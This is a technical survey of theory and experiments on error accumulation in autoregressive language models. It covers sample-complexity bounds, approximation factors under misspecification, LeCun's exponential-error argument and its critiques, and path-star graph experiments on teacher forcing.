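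Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, then found the best possible rate. For binary tokens, about d/ε₀ traces, plus a term for the chance of unrepresentative data, are enough to keep the chance of any wrong token in a trace below ε₀. Learning to predict a single next token takes the same number of examples. This comparison counts a complete trace as one example, so it does not mean that long traces are as easy to collect as single tokens.

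Li's method is impractical because, for every new prompt, it builds a graph of all the traces that rules in the class could produce. Choosing any rule that fits the training traces is easier, but Li proved that this can do worse by a factor of log T. A rule that fits all the training traces may still be wrong at some step of a new one, and a longer trace has more steps where it can be wrong.

Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, avoid this drawback by voting. They fit several rules to random resamples of the traces and let the majority choose each token. If 18 rules each make one mistake in a trace, all at different steps, no rule gets the whole trace right, but the vote is right at every step. For binary tokens, this achieves Li's rate. The number of voters grows only with the logarithm of the length, from 18 for traces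 of 1,000 tokens to 28 for a million when the allowed chance of failure is 1%. Voting multiplies the computation per generated token by the number of voters, but Altabaa and colleagues show that a single rule can learn to do the same from further prompts labeled by the vote.

All these methods control errors in the trace, even when only the answer matters. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) points out this asymmetry and asks whether teacher forcing is always the right way to use traces. A learner could in principle reach the correct answer through different steps from the expert's, but a bound on the chance of any wrong token counts every such output as a failure.

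## When the model cannot represent its target

The length-free guarantee for log loss assumes that the policy class contains the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues give several reasons this assumption may fail in practice. A model of limited size cannot represent the distribution of all text on the internet. A small student model may be unable to match the large teacher model it imitates. The expert may also use context that the learner cannot see, as when the end of a long document depends on an opening that no longer fits in the model's input. A problem is called misspecified when no policy in the class equals the expert.

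### The approximation factor

If the learner has to return a policy from the class Π, it can at best match the policy in Π that is closest to the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore look for guarantees of the form

D²(P_π̂, P_π*) ≤ C · min D²(P_π, P_π*) + a term that vanishes as n grows,

where D² is the squared Hellinger distance between whole outputs and the minimum is over all π in Π. The number C is the approximation factor. With unlimited data, the learned model may still be C times as far from the expert as the best model in the class, in terms of D².

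When scores lie between 0 and 1, a model's average score differs from the expert's by at most D, so the guaranteed bound on this difference grows with √C. If the best model has a D² of 0.0001, its average score is within 0.01 of the expert's. With C = 100, the learned model's average score is guaranteed only to be within 0.1 of the expert's. For long outputs, the guarantee depends on whether C must grow with T.

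### How the log loss can select the worse model

It does grow for the log loss, as a simplified version of an example by Rohatgi and colleagues shows. Suppose the expert has one correct answer of T tokens for each prompt, and the class contains only two models. Model A gives each correct token a probability of one half on 0.1% of prompts. Model B gets the first token wrong with probability 0.2 on a different 7% of prompts. Both are otherwise perfect. For long answers, A is wrong 0.1% of the time and B 1.4% of the time.

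Every token of a failed answer adds to A's log loss, so its average per output is 0.001 × T × ln 2, or about 0.0007T. B's average is 0.07 × ln(1/0.8), or about 0.0156, at any length. A has the lower log loss for answers of up to 22 tokens. For longer answers B does, so training on enough data selects B even though it produces fourteen times as many wrong outputs.

In the original example, B's fault becomes more common as T grows, and the approximation factor is of order T log W, where W is the largest ratio of the expert's probability for a token to a model's. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove an upper bound of the same order for any fixed level of confidence. If W is unbounded, no finite factor holds. A model that gives probability zero to one rare token has infinite log loss, so training rules it out even if it is otherwise excellent.

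### A constant factor in principle

The recordings contain enough information to avoid this. Rohatgi and colleagues apply the ρ-estimator, a method that the statisticians Baraud and Birgé developed for misspecified problems. It compares models in pairs. If r is the probability that model π gave to a recorded run divided by the probability that a rival gave to it, the run contributes

(1 − √r)/(1 + √r)

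to the case against π. This number always lies between −1 and 1, so one run cannot outweigh hundreds of others, whereas its log loss can grow without limit as the run gets longer. The method adds up these contributions for every pair and returns the model whose worst comparison is the least bad.

When answers are 100 tokens long, the prompts on which A fails add 0.001 to the average evidence against A, and the prompts on which B fails subtract 0.0039 from it. The ρ-estimator therefore correctly selects A.

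For any finite class, this method has an approximation factor that does not depend on T, and it needs no limit on W. The constant in the proof is 68 and D² never exceeds 2, so the guarantee is informative only if the best model's D² is below about 0.03. Computation is a larger obstacle, because the method has to find the strongest rival for each candidate model, which is impractical for a class as large as the possible weights of a neural network.

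A student with access to its teacher's probabilities can maximise a simpler objective, the sum of log(P_π(o) + P_π*(o)) over the recorded outputs o, with the same kind of guarantee. Because the teacher's probability is inside the logarithm, an output to which the student assigns zero probability adds at most ln 2 to the loss. Rohatgi and colleagues do not expect an efficient way to optimise this objective in general either.

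### Objectives that add up token by token

Standard training adds up a separate loss for each token. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for some model classes without parameter sharing, every objective of this form has a factor of at least order T, even with unlimited data. For these classes, no choice of per-token loss can achieve a constant factor.

Their proof uses a guessing game. Prompts are random strings of T bits, and the expert answers every prompt with the same secret T-bit string, z. For each step, the learner chooses a template, also a string of T bits. At step t, the model writes bit t of that step's template if its output so far agrees with the template, but it writes an error symbol if the prompt equals the template. The best model uses z as the template at every step, so it fails on only one prompt in 2^T.

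Without parameter sharing, a sum of per-token losses splits into T separate problems, and the loss at step t depends only on the first t bits of z. The learner must therefore guess the remaining bits of the template for that step. Its guess for the next bit is wrong half the time, and it then needs a new template. On average, it uses at least (T + 1)/2 different templates, and each one adds a prompt on which the model fails. For T = 100, the factor is about 50.

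The learner could avoid the problem by reading z from one complete answer and using it as the template throughout. Using a single set of parameters for all steps would have the same effect. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, share their weights across positions, so the theorem does not directly cover them. The errors in the construction are also too rare to notice, since the best model fails on one prompt in 2¹⁰⁰ and the learner on about 50 in 2¹⁰⁰. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave finding a stronger construction as an open problem.

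### A barrier for efficient algorithms

An algorithm that isn't limited to per-token losses might still achieve a small factor quickly. Rohatgi and colleagues study this possibility in autoregressive linear models. Such a model computes d numerical features of the prompt, the tokens so far, and a candidate for the next token. A weighted sum of these features determines the candidate's probability. Training adjusts the d weights but not the features, and the same weights apply at every position.

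The lower bound relies on a cryptographic assumption, learning parity with noise. Each example consists of a random bit string and a one-bit label, which indicates whether the string has an odd number of ones in a fixed, secret set of positions, though the label is sometimes wrong. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish these examples from examples with random labels. The proof spreads the information in the label over T tokens, each of which looks almost like a fair coin toss. An efficient learner with a small enough approximation factor would detect the pattern, which would contradict the assumption.

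The theorem rules out factors up to exp((log max(d, T))^(1−c)) for any fixed c > 0, even for learners that may return a different kind of model. Such factors grow more slowly than any power of T, so the theorem does not rule out a factor of √T. It does not apply to a student that can look up its teacher's token probabilities. For two-token vocabularies and weights of bounded size, Rohatgi and colleagues give an algorithm with a factor of order T/K for any constant K, though its running time rises steeply with K.

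### A rare context and a shared parameter

*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) narrows this gap for two-token vocabularies. It starts with an example of a linear model with one parameter.

Every output is a string of T bits. After a common prompt, the expert writes T fair coin tosses. After a rare prompt, which has probability 1/T, it writes T ones. The parameter θ can be anything from 0 to 1, and the model writes a 1 with probability

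1/(1 + e^(−θ)) after a rare prompt and 1/(1 + e^(−θ/√T)) after a common one.

With θ = 0, the model writes each bit by a fair coin toss, which is exactly right after common prompts and almost always wrong after rare ones. With θ = 1 and T = 100, it writes a 1 with probability 0.73 after a rare prompt and 0.525 after a common one. The table gives the excess log loss per output. Its last two rows give the largest possible difference between the expert's and the model's average scores, for any score between 0 and 1.

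| | T = 100 | T = 1,000 | T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess log loss, θ = 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Excess log loss, θ = 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| D², θ = 0 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| D², θ = 1 | 0.081 | 0.063 | 0.062 |
| D² for θ = 1 divided by D² for θ = 0 | 4 | 32 | 309 |
| Largest score difference, θ = 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Largest score difference, θ = 1 | about 0.2 | about 0.2 | about 0.2 |

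θ = 1 gives the lowest log loss over the whole range of θ. After a rare prompt, a fair coin has a log loss of 0.69 per token, or 0.69T per output. The rare prompt has probability 1/T, so it contributes 0.69 to the expected log loss. Raising θ to 1 reduces this contribution to 0.31 and adds only about 0.12 for the common prompts.

The improvement after rare prompts is nearly useless if only a complete string of ones counts as a success. At T = 100, the chance of writing such a string rises from about 10⁻³⁰ to about 10⁻¹⁴. Meanwhile, the output after a common prompt now contains too many ones. The surplus is about half a standard deviation at every length, so it can be detected with a score that depends on the number of ones.

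More data would not help, because the table uses the exact average log loss rather than an estimate from a sample. A better optimiser would not help either, because the log loss is convex in θ and θ = 1 is its global minimum. Exposure bias plays no part, because the expert's bits are independent given the prompt and the model never uses its own earlier bits to predict the next one, so an early error cannot cause a later one.

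This happens because the two measures treat a rare prompt differently. A prompt of probability 1/T can add at most 2/T to D², however badly the model handles it, but it can add a constant amount to the log loss, which sums over all T tokens. Because the prompts share a parameter, fitting the rare prompt also changes the model's behavior on the common ones. If each kind of prompt had its own parameter, training would leave the parameter for common prompts at 0 and set the one for rare prompts to 1, which would minimize D². Parameter sharing reduces the data needed when the class contains the expert, but in this example it makes the model worse.

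### A factor of √T, and no better

Jiang and colleagues then ask how small a factor an efficient learner can achieve if it must return a model from the class (proper learning). For linear models with two tokens and bounded weights and features, they give a polynomial-time algorithm with a factor of order min(d, √T).

When d is larger than √T, the algorithm gives each recorded run a weight between 0 and 1 and follows the weighted gradient of the log loss. It chooses the weights so that a few unusual runs cannot dominate any direction in the parameter space. It can nearly discard a few runs with little harm, but not many ordinary ones. The algorithm also adds the unweighted gradient, multiplied by a small number τ, to keep enough of the log loss's curvature to guide the search.

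Suppose the best model badly underestimates the probability of a fraction α of the runs. Those runs cause an error of order α/τ through the weighted gradient and τTα through the unweighted one. Raising τ reduces the first error but increases the second, and the two are equal at τ = 1/√T, where each is of order √T · α. For T = 100, each is of order 10α, compared with the 100α that the unweighted gradient alone would allow.

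When d is at most √T, the algorithm instead fits models to many combinations of data blocks by minimizing log loss, then compares the models on held-out runs. In the rare-context example, some combinations contain few or no rare prompts, so the models fitted to them have θ close to 0. Since d is 1 in that example, the algorithm's factor is constant.

A matching lower bound shows that √T is the best factor that holds for every d, unless NP is contained in BPP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof of a "yes" answer. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised algorithm can solve quickly with a small chance of error. Most complexity theorists believe that NP is not contained in BPP.

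The proof uses Label Cover, the problem of labelling the points of a network so that the labels at the two ends of each connection satisfy a given rule. It is NP-hard to distinguish networks in which some labelling satisfies every connection from networks in which every labelling fails on most of them. Jiang and colleagues turn each network into a learning problem whose parameters represent a labelling. If a perfect labelling exists, the best model's D² is at most of order 1/√T. If every labelling fails on most connections, every model has a small bias on a constant fraction of prompts. Over T tokens, that bias shifts the number of ones by about a standard deviation, so D² is at least a constant. A learner with a factor well below √T would return a model with a clearly lower D² in the first case than in the second, and so would distinguish the two kinds of network.

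The theorem depends on the restriction to proper learning. In these problems, the prompt contains a sign that determines the expert's bias, and a program outside the class could read that sign and reproduce the expert exactly. The theorem therefore leaves open whether learners that may return other kinds of model can efficiently do better than √T. It also leaves open the best factor when d is smaller than √T.

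### Measuring error in joint KL

All these factors refer to Hellinger distance. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, argue that the growth with T comes from that choice. They measure both the learned model and the best model in the class by the KL divergence between whole output distributions, or joint KL, which is the excess log loss per output. For a class with one shared rule for all steps, they prove a guarantee of the form

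KL(P_π*‖P_π̂) ≤ (1 + η) · min KL(P_π*‖P_π) + an estimation error of order TG log(|Π|/δ)/n,

up to constants, for any fixed η > 0 and with probability at least 1 − δ. They assume that the logarithm of the expert's probability for a token divided by the model's never exceeds G. The approximation factor does not depend on T, but the estimation error, which comes from having finitely many recordings, grows in proportion to T.

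With unlimited data, the length-free factor follows almost by definition, because training minimises the log loss and the model with the lowest average log loss also has the lowest joint KL. The theorem's substantive claim is about how quickly training approaches that model. Joint KL also equals the sum of its per-token terms, whereas the corresponding sum for squared Hellinger distance can be up to T times the distance between whole outputs, so token-by-token analyses lose a factor of T.

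Xu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order T/n on the estimation error. Their proof uses classes with a separate rule for every step, but the growth can also occur with a shared rule. Suppose two candidate experts behave identically except after a rare prompt, which has probability 1/n. After that prompt, at each of T places, one expert writes *big* rather than *large* with probability 0.6 and the other does so with probability 0.4. With probability of about 0.37, none of the n recordings contains the prompt. A learner that must return one of the two candidates then has to guess, and a wrong guess gives a joint KL of 0.081T/n. For n = 10,000 and T = 1,000, this is 0.0081, but the expert's and the model's average scores can differ by at most 0.0001, because they behave differently only after a prompt that has probability 0.0001.

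A rare context can make joint KL grow with T either because data for it are missing (estimation error) or because the model class cannot fit it (approximation error). Hellinger distance limits the context's contribution in both cases.

Xu and colleagues prefer joint KL because it matches the training objective and because more data reduces estimation error but not approximation error. They call the growth under Hellinger distance an artefact of the metric. In the rare-context example, however, the two measures favour different models. Joint KL favours θ = 1, which training selects, so training appears successful by that measure. But at T = 100, a score between 0 and 1 can differ from the expert's by 0.2 for θ = 1 and by only 0.01 for θ = 0, whichever distance is used in the analysis.

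Pinsker's inequality turns a bound on joint KL into a guarantee for such scores, but the guarantee can be weak. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the lowest joint KL stays constant while the lowest D² falls as 1/T. At a joint KL of 0.44, Pinsker's inequality allows a score difference of 0.47 at every length. Rohatgi and colleagues also object that every model in the class can have infinite joint KL even when the best D² is tiny, because a model's joint KL is infinite if it gives zero probability to even one token that the target can produce. The assumption about G excludes this case.

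The better measure depends on how errors matter. Hellinger distance treats an output with a single fatal error much like one that is almost completely wrong, which suits a proof or a program. If an output earns credit for each correct token, θ = 1 does better after rare prompts, where it gets 73% of the tokens right instead of 50%. The log loss reflects this improvement, but D² barely changes.

### From linear models to transformers

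The last layer of a transformer is also linear. It computes a weighted sum of features for each possible token and converts the sums into probabilities. Freezing all earlier layers would give an autoregressive linear model. Ordinary training also changes the features, though, and a transformer can learn ones that separate a rare context from a common one. The fault in the one-parameter example could then disappear. A small student has less capacity to learn such features than a large model.

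The computational lower bound of Rohatgi and colleagues extends to transformers if transformers can represent the linear models in its proof, because the best transformer is then at least as close to the expert as the best linear model. An efficient transformer learner with a small factor would therefore also break the cryptographic assumption. The computational bound of Jiang and colleagues does not extend in this way, because it applies only to learners that return a linear model from the given class. Both bounds concern the worst case, with targets built from hidden parities or hard puzzles, and neither implies that training must fail on ordinary text.

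The algorithms are harder to transfer. The √T method relies on fixed features and a log loss that is convex in the weights. A transformer learns its features, and its loss is not convex in the weights. Xu and colleagues' guarantee covers more general classes but assumes that training finds the lowest log loss. They leave transformers to future work and report no large-scale experiments.

For long texts, the approximation factor may be uninformative. If a model writes *big* with probability 0.6 where the expert uses 0.5, its D² is 0.80 after 100 such choices and 1.99 after 1,000, close to the maximum of 2. Even a factor of 1 then guarantees almost nothing. At T = 100, a factor of √T is useful only if the best model's D² is below 0.2. Rohatgi and colleagues themselves question whether this notion of misspecification is meaningful for pre-training language models. The notion is better suited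 to a student that learns short answers from a teacher it can nearly match.

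## The argument that language models' errors grow exponentially

The best-known claim about error accumulation in language models uses none of this theory and fits on one slide. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, pictures all possible token sequences as a tree in which the correct answers form a small subtree. Each new token has a probability e of taking the answer outside that subtree. With T for the length, where LeCun writes n, the whole answer is correct with probability

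(1 − e)^T.

This goes to zero as T grows. LeCun concludes that autoregressive language models, which generate one token at a time and take their own earlier output as input, are "doomed".

### The formula and its history

LeCun presented the slides as his opening statement at NYU's debate *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* on 24 March 2023, and then posted the argument on Twitter. A Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always make mistakes"), reproduces the posts. In them he grants that training can make e smaller, and that learning from human ratings may do so too, but he argues that only a model that does not generate token by token would avoid exponential error growth.

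The slides for his Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), give the formula without stating any conditions. In the same month, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the independence of errors is "a very strong assumption" (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He added this assumption to the slide for a New York seminar, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (2025). In the slides for a lecture at Brown University, *World Models* (2026), he omits the formula and instead objects that agents built on language models choose actions without predicting their consequences.

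Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, made a related argument about compositional tasks such as multiplying long numbers, where each step uses the results of earlier ones. If a wrong intermediate result rarely leads to a correct final answer, accuracy falls quickly as the number of steps grows. LeCun cites the paper in his later slides.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, state the argument more exactly. It assumes that each prompt has a single right response, and that the model's next token is wrong with probability about e whenever the preceding tokens are right. The chance that the model matches a response of T tokens exactly is about (1 − e)^T. With e = 0.01 and 200 tokens, the chance of at least one wrong token is 0.866.

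### Perfect outputs and numbers of mistakes

Bachmann and Nagarajan cite LeCun for the worry that small errors ruin long outputs. They also cite earlier work by Kääriäinen and by Ross and Bagnell, which they say expressed it "in a different form". The earlier results concern the expected number of mistakes, which grows at most quadratically, while LeCun's formula gives the chance of making none, which falls exponentially.

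Both begin with the first mistake. Let p_t be the probability that it has happened by step t. With a constant e,

p_t = 1 − (1 − e)^t.

Let p_t be the probability of at least one mistake in the first t steps, if each step independently has error probability e. LeCun's result is 1 − p_T, so it depends only on the value at the last step. Ross and Bagnell's proof counts every step from the first mistake on, so it adds up all the values from p₁ to p_T. For e = 0.01 and T = 100, p_T is 0.63 and the sum is 37.2 steps. When eT is small, p_t is close to et and the sum is close to eT²/2. Kääriäinen's count starts the same way, but a second change of label cancels the first.

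None of these quantities grows exponentially. For e = 0.01, LeCun's formula gives a probability of a nonsensical answer of 0.096 after 10 tokens, 0.18 after 20 and 0.63 after 100, although he told Fridman that this probability "increases exponentially" with length. Doubling the length at most doubles it. Only the probability of a perfect answer changes exponentially, and it decays. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, puts its half-life, the length at which half of all answers are still correct, at roughly ln 2/e, which is 69 tokens for e = 0.01 and 693 for e = 0.001.

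For the risk itself to grow exponentially, mistakes would have to make further mistakes more likely without limit. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes such a process. If q is the risk at a step with a clean history and c is the effect of each earlier error, the risk at step t is

q_t = q + c(q₁ + … + q_{t−1}).

Subtracting the equation for one step from the equation for the next gives q_t = q(1 + c)^(t−1). With q = 0.001 and c = 0.05, the risk is 0.125 at step 100. At step 143 the expression exceeds 1, so it is no longer a probability. The paper offers this recurrence as an intuition and does not fit c to data.

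### What independence adds

LeCun's definition of e settles more than it appears to. A prefix outside the subtree has no correct continuation, so by definition no later token can bring the answer back. Now let e_t be the probability that token t leaves the subtree when every earlier token has stayed inside. The chain rule of probability gives

P(correct) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − e_T)

exactly, however the errors depend on one another. LeCun's formula follows if all the e_t are equal, and independence adds nothing further. The argument for one prompt therefore comes down to how e_t behaves along a correct answer.

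Dependence does matter when e is an average over many prompts. Suppose the model never errs on half of the prompts and errs with probability 0.02 per token on the others. The average is 0.01, so the formula predicts that 13% of 200-token answers will be correct. The actual figure is 51%, because all the errors fall on half of the prompts.

*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies the formula to puzzles that take many moves, with e = 0.05. It treats the result as an upper bound on success, on the grounds that one error makes the next more likely. But this dependence can't lower the chance of an error-free output, because that chance isn't affected by what happens after the first error. For a fixed average error rate, clustering raises the chance, because the errors fall in fewer outputs. For example, two steps that each fail 10% of the time both succeed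 in 81% of runs if they fail independently, and in 90% if they always fail together.

Fridman objected that there might be a "gravitational pull towards the truth", because most training text is broadly right. LeCun replied that developers can fine-tune a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that the remaining prompts are too varied to cover. He mentioned that replacing a few words of a prompt with their equivalents in another language can make a model produce nonsense. His reply is a reason to expect a high e on unusual prompts, where even a one-word answer may be wrong. It supports the exponential argument only if the model's own output keeps creating similarly unusual contexts.

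### A chain with recovery

In many tasks a mistake is a state of the work that later steps can repair, like a wrong sum that the model notices two lines further on. Suppose a model that is on track slips with probability e at each step, and one that is off track recovers with probability r. If x_t is the probability of being off track after step t, and x₀ = 0, then

x_t = (1 − r)x_{t−1} + e(1 − x_{t−1}) = e + (1 − e − r)x_{t−1}.

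Solving this in the same way as Kääriäinen's recurrence gives

x_t = e/(e + r) · [1 − (1 − e − r)^t].

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, the model spends 0.01/0.21, or about 5%, of its time off track in the long run. In the table, e stays at 0.01 and r varies.

| Recovery rate | Long-run share off track | Expected steps off track, T = 100 | Expected steps off track, T = 1,000 | Chance of being on track at step 1,000 |
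|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 100% | 37.2 | 901 | 0.00004 |
| r = e = 0.01 | 50% | 28.7 | 475.5 | 0.50 |
| r = 0.2 | 4.8% | 4.6 | 47.4 | 0.95 |

When r = 0, the chain matches Ross and Bagnell's worst case after a slip, with the slips spread evenly over the run, and the last column is LeCun's formula. When r = e, the expression for x_t becomes Kääriäinen's, ½[1 − (1 − 2e)^t]. When r = 0.2, each departure lasts five steps on average, and the expected time off track soon grows linearly.

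The chance of never slipping is the same in every row: 0.37 for 100 steps and 0.00004 for 1,000. Recovery helps a great deal if only the final answer matters, but it doesn't help if the user needs a text without a single false statement.

Assuming a single recovery rate can also hide the effect of permanent errors. Suppose the model recovers from 90% of its errors at the rate of 0.2, but the other 10% are permanent. Permanent errors occur about once in a thousand steps, so exponential decay returns, with a half-life of a little over 700 steps instead of 69. Miranda defines e from the start as the rate of unrecoverable errors, which preserves the algebra but does not establish how often such errors happen.

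In *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) gave a small Llama model the false opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple". The model continued with "Wait, no that's not true" and named Facebook instead. On other tries it went along with the false premise. Sawtell-Rickson found the model stricter when the prompt announced a factual statement. A few tries with one sentence cannot give a value for r, but they show that r isn't always zero.

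Recovery can also come from outside the model. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest a program that checks each step and backtracks when it finds an error. Miranda's example of a checker is Lean, which verifies mathematical proofs. If each attempt at a step succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that 1,000 steps all succeed at the first attempt is about 10⁻⁴⁶. With a perfect checker and up to four independent attempts per step, each step fails once in 10,000 times, and the chance that the whole sequence succeeds is 0.90. A real proof is harder, because Lean will accept a valid step that doesn't help complete the proof. Miranda proposes testing whether the chain or (1 − e)^T better fits success rates at different lengths, but gives no results.

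### The debate on LessWrong

Users of the forum LessWrong discussed recovery at length under the post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*. The post quotes a commenter, Razied, who defends LeCun with an example from chess. In the example, a model analysing a game writes that the queen was captured when it was not. Chess books don't contain this kind of mistake, so the text no longer resembles the training data. The model then treats the capture as a fact, and its next moves make even less sense.

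The defence then compares this with behaviour cloning, which needs data like DAgger's. For a language model, that data would be a collection of its own mistakes with corrections, which Razied thought would have to be many times larger than the internet. The post replies that corrections of small deviations would be enough, since the model could stop a mistake before it grew. It adds that human language may already contain the patterns of thought needed to do this, but calls the idea speculative.

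One objection to LeCun's argument is that "inner monologue works", which *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attributes to the writer Gwern. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can correct a wrong result along the way, so the probability of a wrong final answer can fall as the text gets longer. This is the chain with r above zero, and it refutes the claim that every extra token makes the final answer less reliable, but it doesn't show how r compares with e on long tasks.

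A defender of LeCun then offered an argument without e. Let p be the distribution of human text and q the model's. The average log-probability per token that p gives to the model's text is −(KL(q‖p) + H(q)), where H, the entropy, measures how unpredictable a source is. For human text it is −H(p). If the difference

τ = KL(q‖p) + H(q) − H(p)

is positive, a typical text by the model is less probable under p than a typical human text by a factor of e^(−τT), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. The commenter argued that τ must be positive.

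τ need not be positive. If people write *big* and *large* equally often, every sequence of these choices is equally probable under p, so τ is 0 whatever proportions the model uses. If people write *big* 60% of the time and the model always does, τ is −0.16 per choice, and the model's text is more probable under p than typical human text. Long outputs do become easier to tell apart from human writing, as the earlier calculation with Pinsker's inequality suggests, but that does not make them worse. The post's author similarly answered that the model doesn't need to reproduce a human sequence, only to continue sensibly at each point.

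The chess example soon weakened as well. In the same test, GPT-4 made legal moves until about move 30, when it stopped tracking the board correctly and suggested three illegal ones. A later commenter in the thread reported being "less and less convinced" that language models are doomed.

### How many answers count as correct

Bachmann and Nagarajan's version has one right response per prompt. LeCun's subtree can contain many, and a larger subtree means a smaller e.

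*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) allows for this with a tolerance. An output is acceptable if its distance from a reference output is at most η. For code, the distance could be the number of failed tests. If errors are independent, with e = 0.01 and T = 200, only 13% of outputs contain no errors, but about 98% contain five or fewer. With a fixed tolerance, the chance of an acceptable output still eventually falls as the text gets longer, since an output of 2,000 tokens has 20 errors on average. If the tolerance is instead a share of the text, say 5% of the tokens, that chance approaches 1 as the text gets longer.

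The paper also assumes that extending two sequences never brings them closer together, so later tokens cannot undo an error. This assumption holds when error is measured by counting wrong tokens, but it fails for a calculation that contains a wrong step and still ends with the right number.

### Whether e can fall as tasks lengthen

To keep the same chance of success on tasks ten times as long, a model needs a tenth of the error rate. In Razied's summary, halving e would be "a truly outstanding feat" but would only double the length of coherent text. The formula doesn't show how hard it is to halve e, however. If developers halved e every year, the workable length would double every year. LeCun is right that e will not reach zero, but for a task of length T, e only has to be well below 1/T.

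Such a fall is possible in theory. Under Foster and colleagues' conditions, the bound on the chance of any disagreement in a whole run does not depend on T, so an e that is the same at every step would have to shrink in proportion to 1/T. The error rate could also rise. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a formula in which the rate per step can grow exponentially with the length of a repetitive task, so accuracy drops suddenly at a certain length.

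Arbuzov and colleagues argue that averaging over all tokens is misleading. They separate k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, from the rest, which grammar and the surrounding text largely determine:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(T−k).

If e_non is negligible, everything depends on how k grows. The table uses e_key = 0.01.

| Number of key tokens, k | Length at which half of outputs are correct |
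|---|---|
| Every token | 69 |
| 9% of tokens | 766 |
| √T | About 4,760 |
| ln T | About 10³⁰ |
| Never more than 20 | None: at least 82% stay correct |

The evidence supports the second row better than the later ones. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If the share of these key tokens stays constant, the decay is eleven times slower but still exponential. They hypothesize that k grows more slowly than this, reasoning that even a book-length argument rests on a limited number of critical decisions. The error rate on the other tokens, e_non, also has to keep falling as the text grows, because at a constant 0.0001 it alone would reduce the chance of a flawless output to 37% at 10,000 tokens.

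Arbuzov and colleagues also point to majority voting, which means having a model answer a question several times and taking the most common answer. It raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 points. They think that uniformly compounding errors would rule out such a gain, but voting can help even if every token has the same independent chance of error. If 40% of the attempts are right and the wrong ones are scattered over many different answers, the most common answer is the right one. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that their model combines other people's findings and that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together.

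The same arithmetic applies to LeCun's alternative, which is to plan with a world model, a program that predicts the consequences of actions. Sawtell-Rickson points out that this model's errors would accumulate too. The slides for *World Models* describe applying such a model "auto-regressively", with each prediction feeding the next. LeCun's design also includes higher levels that make long-range predictions with less detail. In the formula, this would reduce T rather than e.

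### When the model never learns the right step

All these versions of the argument rest on the assumption that the model predicts the next token well as long as the preceding ones are right. Bachmann and Nagarajan's main claim is that teacher forcing can fail to produce such a model. A checker that repairs occasional slips then helps much less, because the model has no good plan to return to.

They demonstrate it with path-star graphs. Several arms of equal length lead away from a start node, and the goal is the last node of one arm. The model receives the connections in random order, along with the start and the goal, and must write out the path from start to goal. Only the first node after the start requires a choice. A simple method is to trace the path backwards from the goal, since only one connection leads into each node after the start.

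Teacher forcing makes this method hard to learn. During training, the model is given the correct previous node, so it can predict the next one by looking up a single connection. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions. Once the model has learned the shortcut, only the loss on the first node can still train it to find the whole path. Finding the path takes a chain of correct look-ups, and getting all but one of them right barely reduces the loss. If there are ten candidate operations for each of five look-ups, the model has to search 100,000 combinations with little to guide it.

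Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 graphs each, including a pre-trained GPT-2 and Mamba, which is not a transformer. The models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same size with d arms, they chose the right arm about one time in d, which is the rate expected from guessing. When given a random first node, nearly all the models followed that node's arm to its end, which confirmed that they were using the shortcut.

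This failure does not depend on length. With five arms and four nodes to write, the model gets the first node wrong 80% of the time and gets each later node right when given the true previous node. The average error is 0.2 per node, so the constant-e formula predicts 41% success, but the actual rate is 20%. With 40 nodes per arm, the average error would be only 0.02, but success would still be 20%.

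A checker could make this task feasible, because a model that picks among five arms at random needs only five attempts on average. If the task required ten such choices in a row and the checker could only check them all together, the model would need almost ten million attempts on average.

Two changes to training supported the explanation. Models trained to write the path from goal to start solved the task. When uninformative tokens replaced the true previous nodes in the input, some models solved the easier graphs, but in most cases the models could not fit even the training data.

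### Path-star since 2024

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) disputes the conclusion that next-token training is unsuited to planning. Even with new graphs throughout training, standard models failed on graphs of only nine nodes. But they learned small versions of the task after modest changes that kept teacher forcing, such as hiding some of the true nodes, mixing graphs of different sizes, or sometimes asking for a path to a node partway along an arm. Frydenlund argues that these changes work by giving the model easier versions of the same search to learn from. Several of them leave the shortcut available, so blocking it is not essential for learning the task.

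Frydenlund also questions whether planning is what makes the task hard. In one experiment, the model first had to list the two end nodes of every arm. It could identify the end nodes but usually could not pair them, and only 4 of 80 training runs solved the task. Pairing them requires following connections but not choosing between arms. However, none of Frydenlund's methods worked reliably as the graphs grew, so his results show that the task can be learned, but not that next-token training handles it well.

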